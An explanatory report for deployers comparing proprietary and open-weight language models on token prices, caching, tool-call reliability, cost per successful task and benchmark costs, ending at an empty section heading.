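# Choosing between frontier and open-weight language models: cost, context window and tool-use reliability

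## What a deployer is choosing between

Large language models are computer programs that read text and write text in reply. Many organisations now use them in products and internal systems, for example to answer customers, sort insurance claims or do routine programming. The person or organisation that builds such a system is the deployer. Most deployers don't run the model themselves. Their software sends a request over the internet to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines, returns the model's text and charges for it. The deployer's software and the host's communicate through an API (application programming interface).

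A proprietary model is available only through its developer or the developer's chosen partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, and run the model on suitable hardware, subject to its licence. Open source is a stricter standard, which Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) defines as also requiring the developer to release the training data and code. Few developers do this. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Frontier models, the most capable at any given date, were usually proprietary in late 2026.

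### Model, host and settings

A deployer may have to choose a host as well as a model. Anthropic, an American developer, sells its proprietary model Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it decides who else may sell it. Any company can host an open-weight model. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) found seven hosts selling it the same day, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Speed varies between hosts. The *MoonshotAI* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace that can send each request to the cheapest or the fastest host, showed three hosts running Kimi K3 at between 61 and 76 tokens per second, with initial delays from 0.57 to 1.35 seconds.

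A deployer can also run an open-weight model itself. Kimi K3, one of the largest, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Serving it takes a machine with many specialised processors, and its licence requires some large commercial users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Smaller models need far less hardware. Those that fit on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier performance within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI.

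A deployer also chooses a model's settings. The most important is reasoning effort, which controls how much working-out the model writes before it answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, has three levels: low, medium and max. Higher effort often gives better answers on hard problems, but it takes longer, and hosts normally bill the working-out as output. Other terms come with the model whether or not the deployer wants them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring, and safeguards that pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. A biotechnology company paying for Fable 5.2 could therefore get a good share of its answers from the less capable model.

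### Reading two price lists

Hosts charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A short common word is usually one token and a long rare word is several. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* page puts the average for English at three to four characters per token. Input tokens are everything the deployer sends, including instructions, documents and earlier messages, and output tokens are what the model writes.

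The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. The Fable figures are from Anthropic's *Pricing* page. Kimi's standard and fast prices are those Willison reported at launch in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Its cache prices are from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a vendor's guide. Its batch prices apply Moonshot's stated discount.

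| US dollars per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| Output | 40.00 | 10.00 |
| Cached input | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Storing input in the cache for 5 minutes | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| Storing input in the cache for 1 hour | 16.00 | 4.00 |
| Batch input / output | 4.00 / 20.00 | 1.20 / 6.00 |
| Fast service, input / output | 16.00 / 80.00 | 4.00 / 20.00 |
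| Stated context window (tokens) | 1 million | 1,048,576 |

Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Moonshot's model for ordinary input and output, but the same for cached input. Cached input is text that the host processed in an earlier request, such as a long set of instructions that opens every conversation, and stored for a few minutes or an hour. Moonshot discounts its input price by 90% for this text, while Anthropic discounts Fable's by 97.5%. For an application that repeats a long history in every request, the overall cost ratio will therefore be less than four to one, provided requests arrive before the cache expires.

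For work that can wait, a deployer can get the batch discount by submitting many requests together and collecting the answers later. Anthropic charges half its standard price for batches, and Moonshot charges 60% of its standard price. Batching suits a nightly run over the day's documents, but not a live customer chat.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. A million tokens is about 1,500 pages, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. The window is a limit on what the host will accept, and a model's usable context may be much shorter. For some models, the price per token also depends on the length of the prompt. A 900,000-token request to Fable 5.2 costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one, but Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt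 passes 100,000 tokens.

The cost per task depends on both these prices and how much a model writes, which varies between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million.

### One tool call, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up a customer's order or change a file, it needs tools, which are functions in another program that the model can request.

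1. The shop's program sends the host the customer's question along with a list of tool definitions. One of them has the name `get_order_status`, a sentence on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal description of the inputs it takes. Here the schema requires one field, the order number.
2. The host turns all this into a single long text. It uses a template, a short script specific to the model, which puts the definitions, the shop's standing instructions and the question into the layout that the developer used in training.
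3. The model continues the text. Instead of an answer it writes a request in the format it learned in training, usually a marker that opens a tool call, then the tool's name and the order number, then a closing marker. So far this is still only text.
4. A parser, part of the host's serving software, finds the markers and converts what lies between them into a structured call, with the tool's name in one field and its inputs in another. The host returns this to the shop's program.
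5. The shop's program checks the call and runs it, looking up order 4417 in the database. The model has no access to the database. If the call had been for a refund, the program could have refused it or held it for a member of staff.
6. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the host. The model now writes the reply to the customer, or asks for another tool.

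A longer job repeats these steps dozens or hundreds of times. The harness is the program that runs this loop, supplies the tools and manages the context.

A tool call can fail because it is invalid, meaning that the parser cannot read it, the tool does not exist, or the inputs do not fit the schema. Software catches these errors easily. A call can also be valid but wrong, such as a correctly formatted request that retrieves another customer's order. These errors show up only when somebody checks whether the task came out right.

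The host supplies the template and the parser. For a proprietary model, the company that trained it usually writes both. For an open-weight model, each host sets up its own, and a fault in either can break a good model's tool calls. A deployer that runs the model itself takes over this work. A deployer also has some control over tool calls through the API. For example, Moonshot AI's *Flagship Model Kimi K3 Pricing* page lists two features introduced with K3 that let a deployer restrict which tool the model may choose and load tool definitions only when a task needs them.

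The second feature saves money, because tool definitions, calls and results all count as tokens. Anthropic's ready-made tools for operating a web browser add about 6,600 tokens to every request that includes them. At Fable 5.2's prices, that many tokens cost about 5 cents as fresh input and about a tenth of a cent from the cache.

### Capability scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A capability score is a benchmark result, or an index combining several, used to rank models overall. As of October 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten evaluations, including tests of office work, business software, terminal programming, research physics, factual recall and reasoning over long documents. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on it at launch. Willison compared this with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for each of Claude Fable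 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place models on one scale even when they have not all been run on the same benchmarks. The estimates are imprecise. Epoch scores the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at about 152 (interval 148 to 159) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158 (interval 155 to 166).

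Results also vary a good deal from test to test, which an average doesn't show. In Anthropic's own comparison of five proprietary models, Fable 5.2 leads on most of the programming and science tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The winner can also depend on the marking scheme. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 when markers use a checklist, but narrowly loses on a combined rating that also covers the quality of the analysis and presentation.

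### How far open-weight models trail

The gap is usually expressed as the time since a proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this delay using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

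Other general indexes give roughly similar figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, from January 2026 to its publication in May. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

The gap looks wider on tests whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in mid-2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind proprietary models on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. These figures are based on the time between the first proprietary model passing a given score on a benchmark and the first open-weight model passing the same score.

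Open-weight models trail further on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably in part because public questions find their way into training data or developers tune their models towards well-known tests. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, claims that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American companies do. Hosting may also contribute to the gap. People who run private benchmarks often avoid the developer's own service and use outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions. If those hosts run the model badly, it looks further behind than it is. The private tests also cover different subjects, with more weight on abstract reasoning. And OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised the proprietary models' scores.

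How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies by subject, even when one organisation does the measuring. Epoch put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about 7 months behind in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Both lags are well above Epoch's general average of four months, although the dates and models also differ.

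Sources also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. In yaroslavvb's plot of the Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then narrowed to between two and three and a half months. In the 17-benchmark data, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. These starting points are a month apart, so much of the disagreement may be due to which release each comparison starts from.

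Months are also an awkward measure of the gap for a buyer, because a short delay can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 and the leader, Fable 5.2, at 368. Proprietary models had gained those 31 points in about three months.

A deployer needs a model that does its particular job often enough at an acceptable price. A lag of four months or ten makes no difference if a model from a year ago could already sort the insurer's claims, but even two months may rule a model out for work that only the newest models can finish. Mozilla uses the METR data to argue that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours. This is too generous, because METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and few businesses could accept that failure rate.

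Models with equal scores may not be equally useful either. Lambert thinks proprietary models have tended to be more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks capture poorly. He expects proprietary models to keep their lead where users keep bringing new problems, and open-weight models to gain ground in repetitive automation. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but a deployer can test it by running both models on its own requests, including unusual ones.

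## Calculating what a finished task costs

Price lists are in dollars per million tokens, but a deployer needs to know the cost of a finished task. That cost also depends on how many tokens each attempt uses, how often attempts fail and how much each failure costs to fix.

### How input tokens add up

The harness resends the whole conversation after each tool call, so the host bills the same text as input repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the input grows this way in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

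Take an agent that starts with s tokens and adds d tokens per turn, where a turn is one model call plus the tool result that follows it. The first call sends s tokens, the second sends s + d, and the nth sends s + (n − 1)d. The total over n turns is

ns + dn(n − 1)/2

With s = 10,000, d = 2,000 and n = 40, the context grows to 88,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a million-token window. The host bills for 1.96 million input tokens in total. The opening 10,000 tokens, sent 40 times, account for 400,000 of these, and the growing history accounts for the rest.

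The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Doubling the job from 40 turns to 80 raises the total to 7.12 million tokens, 3.6 times as many, and cutting it from 40 to 36 saves 17%. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* gives a similar figure for a 100-turn session, with 10% fewer turns saving about 16% of the cost. A model that finishes in fewer steps can therefore be cheaper than one with a lower price per token. Tool design also affects the number of turns. Some coding agents won't return a large file in one piece. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* calls this a mistake because the model then reads the file in five calls instead of one.

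The formula assumes a constant price per token, which some hosts don't offer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a prompt of more than 272,000 input tokens doubles the input and cache rates for the whole request and raises the output rate by 50%. The agent above would exceed that threshold on its 133rd call.

### What caching changes

Nearly all of each request repeats the one before, so the host can bill most of it as cached input. Over the 40 turns, the agent sends 88,000 tokens for the first time and resends 1,872,000. If cached input costs a tenth of the fresh price, the resent tokens cost as much as 187,200 fresh ones. The total input then costs as much as 275,200 fresh tokens, 86% less than it would without caching.

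Actual discounts vary. Cached input costs 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the price of fresh input on Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page, depending on the model, and about 3% on DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page. The table applies each model's own rates to the 40-turn example, including the rate for the shortest cache storage period available. The OpenAI rates come from its *Flagship models* price list.

| Model | Fresh input, per million tokens | Input bill without caching | Input bill with caching |
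|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $15.68 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $19.60 | $2.97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $3.92 | $0.41 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $3.92 | $0.55 |

Fable 5.2's list prices are four times Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but its input for this job costs only 2.3 times as much. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, output adds 80 cents for Fable and 20 cents for Kimi, which raises the overall ratio to 2.7. GPT-6.1 Sol, a proprietary model, has the same list prices as Kimi K3.1 Pro for fresh input and output, but its input bill is about a quarter lower, so an open-weight model is not always cheaper, even per token.

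These comparisons assume that every model takes the same number of turns and splits text into the same number of tokens, but models can differ in both. *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token* (Solovey, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy DoiT, estimates that Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones did.

Caching lowers the cost of a long history, but the cost still grows with each turn. Bolin points out that with caching, computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. The bill grows faster than that because the host charges for every cached token on every call. When cached input costs a tenth of the fresh price, going from 40 turns to 80 multiplies the cached bill by 3.1. In one coding session that exe.dev recorded, cached input made up 87% of the $12.93 total.

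Compaction reduces this growth directly. If the harness replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary after turn 20, the example's total falls from 1.96 million tokens to about 1.25 million, including the call that writes the summary. This cuts token use by 36%, but it lowers a bill that already has the cache discount by only about 25%. The deployer has to weigh that saving against the risk that the summary leaves out something the agent needs later.

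The discount is also easy to lose. A cache works only while the new prompt matches the stored one exactly from the first token, so putting the current time at the top of the instructions can prevent a match. Codex once lost cache matches because a bug listed its tools in an inconsistent order. Caches also expire. Anthropic's do so by default five minutes after the start of the last request that used the stored text. If the agent in the example waits ten minutes for a manager's approval before its final call, the input for that call costs 88 cents on Fable 5.2 instead of about 4 cents.

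*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar et al., 2026) measured the savings from caching on web research tasks by comparing normal caching with a baseline in which a random identifier at the start of each prompt prevented any match. The best caching setup for each of four proprietary models cut costs by between 41% and about 80%. Most of the saving came from a fixed 10,000-token prompt, which was large compared with the rest of the conversation, so the pattern might differ for an agent with short instructions and long tool results. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a case study of one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, in which 99.3% of input came from the cache. This cut the bill by 88.6%, close to the most that a 90% discount on cached input allows.

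### Cost per successful task

If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, a deployer that retries until an attempt succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, so each success costs C/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing models by this figure, with the price of a human expert as the baseline to beat.

A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $0.125 per success. A model that costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 92% of the time costs $1.09 per success, almost nine times as much. Reliability can hardly change which one is cheaper. The expensive model would cost $1.00 per success even if it never failed. The cheap model would have to succeed only 10% of the time to cost that much, and that would still be less than $1.09.

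Such a lopsided answer comes from treating failure as harmless. C/p is the right figure only under three conditions:

- **The deployer detects every failure, at no cost.** This is realistic for code with a good set of automatic tests. It is unrealistic for a summary of a contract, which somebody has to read. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark of image editing, adds 20 seconds of a reviewer's time to every attempt, at $50 an hour. That is 28 cents. Adding it to both models above raises their costs per success to $0.47 and $1.39, and the cheap model's advantage shrinks from almost nine to one to three to one.
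- **A retry does no harm.** An agent that has refunded the wrong customer or sent a wrong email has changed the world, and the second attempt starts from there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts recovery and review effort in the cost per success, along with the failed attempts.
- **Attempts are independent.** A second attempt must have the same chance of success as the first. In practice the tasks that failed once are mostly the hard ones, so retries do worse than first attempts.

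### When a person repairs the failures

Many deployers would not retry at all. If the agent fails to sort an insurance claim, a member of staff sorts it. Let H be the cost of that repair. Every task then ends correctly, at an average cost of

C + (1 − p)H

The two models cost the same when H, the cost of a failure, equals the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate. Here that is $0.90 / 0.12 = $7.50, or nine minutes of somebody's time at $50 an hour. The cheap model is the better buy only if a failure costs less than this. When a repair takes 20 minutes, the cheap model costs $3.43 per task and the expensive one $2.33.

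Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst's note from the investment research firm PitchBook, combines retries with a cost for each failed attempt, H. The formula, (C + (1 − p)H)/p, lowers the break-even for the two models above to $5.90. Rolfes sets the cost of a failure at $17, or ten minutes of an operator's time, and compares Claude Opus 4.8 at $0.60 per attempt with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at about $0.13. Assuming success rates of 90% for Opus and 75% for Muse Spark, a finished task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. The result depends heavily on those assumed rates. With a 15-point advantage, Opus is worth its price once a failure costs more than $2.24, but with a 5-point advantage that threshold rises to $7.93.

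H can also be the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake, which Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call the "price of error" in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They add a similar price for delay. They estimate the price of error for a medical diagnosis at $333, based on the size and frequency of malpractice payouts. This is surely too low as a measure of harm, since it leaves out patients who never sue. They conclude that deployers automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model. But their experiments used single mathematics questions, where the expensive models were worth using if an error cost more than one cent, assuming delay cost nothing. The break-even cost of an error rises in proportion to the price difference between models. If one agent costs $9 more per task and succeeds 12 percentage points more often, the break-even is $75, and the cheaper agent will often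 be good enough.

Undetected failures usually cost more than the ones staff catch, so Solovey adds a separate term for them, the rate of undetected errors multiplied by the cost of cleaning up after them. Even a low rate can change which model costs less. Suppose staff can fix a detected failure for $5, which favours the cheaper model, but one failure in ten reaches a customer and costs $200. The average failure then costs $24.50, more than three times the break-even cost.

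### How call errors compound

The success rate p depends on many smaller steps. If a task needs 20 tool calls and each is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time. At 95% per call, the figure is 36%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent repairs none of them.

Small differences in accuracy per call therefore become large differences in success per task. Under the same assumptions, the 80% and 92% models would have per-call accuracies of 98.9% and 99.6%. A test of single calls would need thousands of examples to tell them apart reliably, and they might look tied on a leaderboard.

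Neither assumption holds exactly. Agents can repair errors, especially invalid calls, because the harness can return an error message and the model can try again. If an agent makes mistakes on 5% of its calls but repairs four in five of those mistakes, 1% of its calls stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 20 calls correctly rises to 82%. Repairs take extra turns, and two more turns in the 40-turn example add 9% to the input tokens. Valid but wrong calls are harder to repair because no error message appears.

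Dependence between errors can raise or lower the task success rate. An early mistake can mislead every later step. For this reason, Peng and colleagues argue that a small loss of accuracy from quantization (storing a model's parameters at lower precision) may matter more in an agent than in a single answer. But when errors cluster in a few attempts, more of the other attempts are error-free. Per-call accuracy can give reason to expect failures on long tasks, but it cannot replace a measured task success rate.

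### Consistency and repeated failures

A model with an average success rate of 80% may succeed every time on four-fifths of the tasks and never on the rest, or it may fail one time in five on every task. Pass^k distinguishes these cases by measuring the probability that a model succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it because a shop needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which suits work where the deployer can check several answers and keep a good one.

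To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The tester calculates pass^k for each task, then averages the results over tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that averaging the success rates first and raising that average to the power k generally gives a different number.

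An example in *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. It compares a set of tasks that each have a 50% chance of success with a set in which half the tasks have a 90% chance and half have 10%. A single attempt succeeds half the time on average in both sets. The table extends the example to repeated runs, where C is again the cost of one attempt.

| | Every task at 50% | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
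|---|---|---|
| Success within two attempts | 75% | 59% |
| Cost per success, up to two attempts | 2.00C | 2.54C |
| pass^2 | 25% | 41% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 21.5% |

In the mixed set, nine-tenths of the tasks that fail the first time are hard ones, so a second attempt rarely helps. The same pattern makes the model more consistent, because it keeps succeeding at the easy tasks. For the same average success rate, retries help less and pass^k is higher when failures are concentrated on particular tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate to the power k when runs share a hidden cause of success or failure. A large gap between the two is a sign that runs are not independent.

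In practice, repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed all eight attempts on 5% of tasks, but it did so on 44% (pass^8). It passed at least one of eight attempts on 87% of tasks (pass@8). So it solved roughly 44% of the tasks every time, 43% only some of the time, and 13% never. Retries can help only with the tasks it solves some of the time.

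Retries also cost more per completed task as the easier tasks are finished. Huang replayed recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks, stopping at the first success or after four attempts. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0%, and the average cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions from the second attempt cost about $3 each, those from the third about $7 and those from the fourth about $10. A deployer whose staff could do the job for $7.50 should therefore stop after three attempts. These retries started from scratch, so an agent that learns why its last attempt failed may do better.

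Predictable failures can cost a deployer less than random ones. If a model always fails on claims with handwritten attachments, the deployer can send those claims straight to staff and avoid paying for failed attempts. This isn't possible when failures are random, so the deployer has to check everything.

### What a deployer has to measure

Published prices give only the rates in these formulas. The other quantities depend on the deployer's own tasks, tools, customers and staff, so they cannot be taken from published data.

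To estimate token use, the deployer first needs the size of its opening prompt, the growth per turn and the number of turns for each model it is considering. One run per task isn't enough. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding tasks four times each for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, and the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. The models' own forecasts don't help much either, because all eight models tested underestimated their token use. C must also include charges other than tokens. At OpenAI's price of $10 per thousand web searches, 20 searches add 20 cents to an attempt.

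The logs should record fresh input, cached input and cache storage separately. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, initially overstated the cost of some configurations by 4.8 to 7.7 times, largely because its cost formula counted cached tokens twice. The share of input that comes from the cache depends on how long users pause between messages, so a test without pauses will overstate it.

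To estimate p, the deployer has to run each model several times on a sample of its own tasks, with the harness and settings it plans to use. These runs also give pass^k and show which kinds of task fail every time. Someone then has to check a sample of the results that passed the automatic tests, since that is the only way to find out how many failures those tests missed. Staff time per repair gives the ordinary part of H. The cost of an error that reaches a customer is usually a guess, but the deployer can still check whether any plausible figure falls on the other side of the break-even point.

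The sample often needs to be larger than people expect. Suppose each model in the example tries a different set of 100 tasks, and they succeed on 80 and 92. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 21.5 percentage points, which puts the break-even cost of a failure between $4 and $35. With about 1,000 tasks for each model, the same success rates would narrow the break-even range to between $6 and $10. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because neither model can benefit from an easier set.

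## What benchmark runs have cost in practice

Artificial Analysis runs many models through the same tasks and publishes what each one costs. List prices are a poor guide to these costs. Claude Fable 5.2's list prices are four times those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but at maximum reasoning effort an average task cost about 21 times as much with Fable 5.2 ($26.54) as with Sol ($1.27). Other pairs of models differ much less in cost than in price, and sometimes the model with the lower list price costs more to use.

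### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

Version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has nine evaluations. The shortest tasks are 3,000 factual recall questions, and the longest are 91 office tasks in which a model may take up to 500 turns. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm uses token counts from each model's host wherever the host reports them, then applies the prices for fresh input, cached input, cache storage, reasoning and answers. It divides each evaluation's cost by its number of tasks and averages the results using the same weights as in the index score.

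Office tasks are less than 2% of the tasks in the index but carry 15% of the weight in the average. If an office task costs $30 and a factual question costs 5 cents, the office tasks add $4.50 to the average and the factual questions add less than a cent. The published figure therefore mostly reflects long agent work. A deployer that only sorts short messages would pay far less per task with any of these models, and the cost ratios between models could also be different.

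The firm estimates the effect of caching on the figure from live measurements of how often each model's input typically comes from the cache, because the hit rate in a single test run may be unusual.

The figure is also a cost per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It is C in the earlier formulas, not C/p, so a model that stops early looks cheap. Dividing by the index score does not fix this, because the score combines pass rates with a measure of how often a model guesses and with ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so it is not a success rate.

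### Costs and scores in late 2026

The table has three groups of rows because Artificial Analysis changed the index twice in the period, and only rows in the same group are comparable. The version 4.1.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, *GLM-5.3-Flash* and *GPT-6 Astra (max)* pages and from a September article by Artificial Analysis (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1. The GLM models are open-weight and come from the Chinese developer Z AI.

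For version 4.3, the OpenAI costs come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), and the OpenAI scores come from a post by the firm that The Code archived. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. The version 5 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page and its October 2026 announcement of the new index.

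| Index version and date | Model | Effort | Score | List price, input / output | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, Aug–Sept | Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 66 | $10 / $50 | $3.76 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | max | 61 | $10 / $50 | $1.67 |
| | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | max | 60 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $0.68 |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | not stated | 57 | $0.15 / $0.50 | $0.09 |
| 4.3, Sept–Oct | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | not stated | 55 | $2 / $10 | $2.11 |
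| | GPT-6 Astra | max | 53 | $10 / $50 | $3.26 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | max | 52 | $2 / $10 | $0.72 |
| 5, Oct–Nov | Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 65 | $8 / $40 | $26.54 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | max | 57 | $10 / $50 | $6.24 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | max | 55 | $2 / $10 | $1.27 |

Models with the same list price can cost very different amounts to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol both have list prices of $2 and $10, but a task cost nearly three times as much with Kimi. Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much as GPT-6 Astra at the same list price. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra but cost more than four times as much per task.

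GLM-5.3 shows the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra's list prices are 7 times GLM-5.3's for input and 11 times for output, but a task cost only 2.5 times as much on Astra as on GLM-5.3. The open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash was still by far the cheapest model in that group, scoring four points below Astra at about a nineteenth of the cost.

How close GLM-5.3 came to Astra depends on the version of the index. It trailed by one point on version 4.1.1, nine on version 4.3 and 25 on version 5, where it scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on version 4.3 and nine behind on version 5. The scales are not identical, but the models compared are the same. Version 5 added private coding tasks and research tasks carried out in a terminal, and 60% of it rests on private questions or held-out answers. A saving at equal scores depends on the scores being reliable, so a deployer can't assume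 from the August figures that GLM-5.3 would handle the deployer's own tasks as well as Astra.

Fable 5.2 costs $25.27 more per task than GPT-6.1 Sol. By the break-even formula from the previous section, if Fable succeeded 10 percentage points more often on a deployer's tasks and those tasks cost the same as the index average, a failure would have to cost more than about $250 for Fable to be worth its price.

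### AA-Briefcase: long office tasks

The 91 office tasks in the index come from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis launched separately in June 2026. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy industry strategy. Each lasts several weeks and has many linked tasks, such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. Professionals from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote them over several months. The model must find what it needs among nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other. The tasks, files and marking criteria are private.

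Each model works alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access, where it can run code, look at files and submit its work. It attempts each task once, in a separate run, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can build on its own earlier work. Other models check each deliverable against a list of pass-or-fail criteria and compare pairs of deliverables on the quality of analysis and presentation. The firm combines the results into an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. In the current version, the judges are all proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using three companies' models reduces the risk that a judge favours its own family, but any bias the three share could still count against open-weight models.

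At launch, the cost per task varied by a factor of about 800, from about 4 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5, which had the highest rating. DeepSeek V4 Flash may have cost so little partly because it stopped early, since the weaker models most often failed by missing relevant files, submitting unusable work or submitting nothing.

Models in the middle of the range give buyers a more useful comparison. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, came third overall. It scored about 90 Elo points below Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much. A 90-point gap means the lower-rated model wins about 37% of head-to-head comparisons. GLM took around 20 minutes per task and Opus around 24. Artificial Analysis also listed the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro among the best combinations of performance and price.

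None of these models could do the work unaided. Fable 5 met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). One pass through the benchmark cost more than $2,800, so each fully correct deliverable cost over $900. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. The stronger models usually failed by overlooking a requirement, often one buried in the files. Their pass rate fell from about 55% on criteria that needed only the instructions to about 40% on those that needed five or more files.

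The most important cost here is paying someone to check and finish the draft, and AA-Briefcase doesn't measure how long that takes. If a $50-an-hour analyst needed half an hour longer for GLM's draft than for Opus's, the extra $25 would probably exceed the saving on tokens.

Models have improved quickly on this office-work benchmark. Claude Opus 5 set a new record in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). By December it was fifteenth on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard with 1,653 points, just behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was twelfth with 1,672. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811. Fable 5.2 was third, though it had the highest score on the overall index, where it cost more than two and a half times as much per task as second-placed Opus 5.5.

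### Why cost per task and price per token diverge

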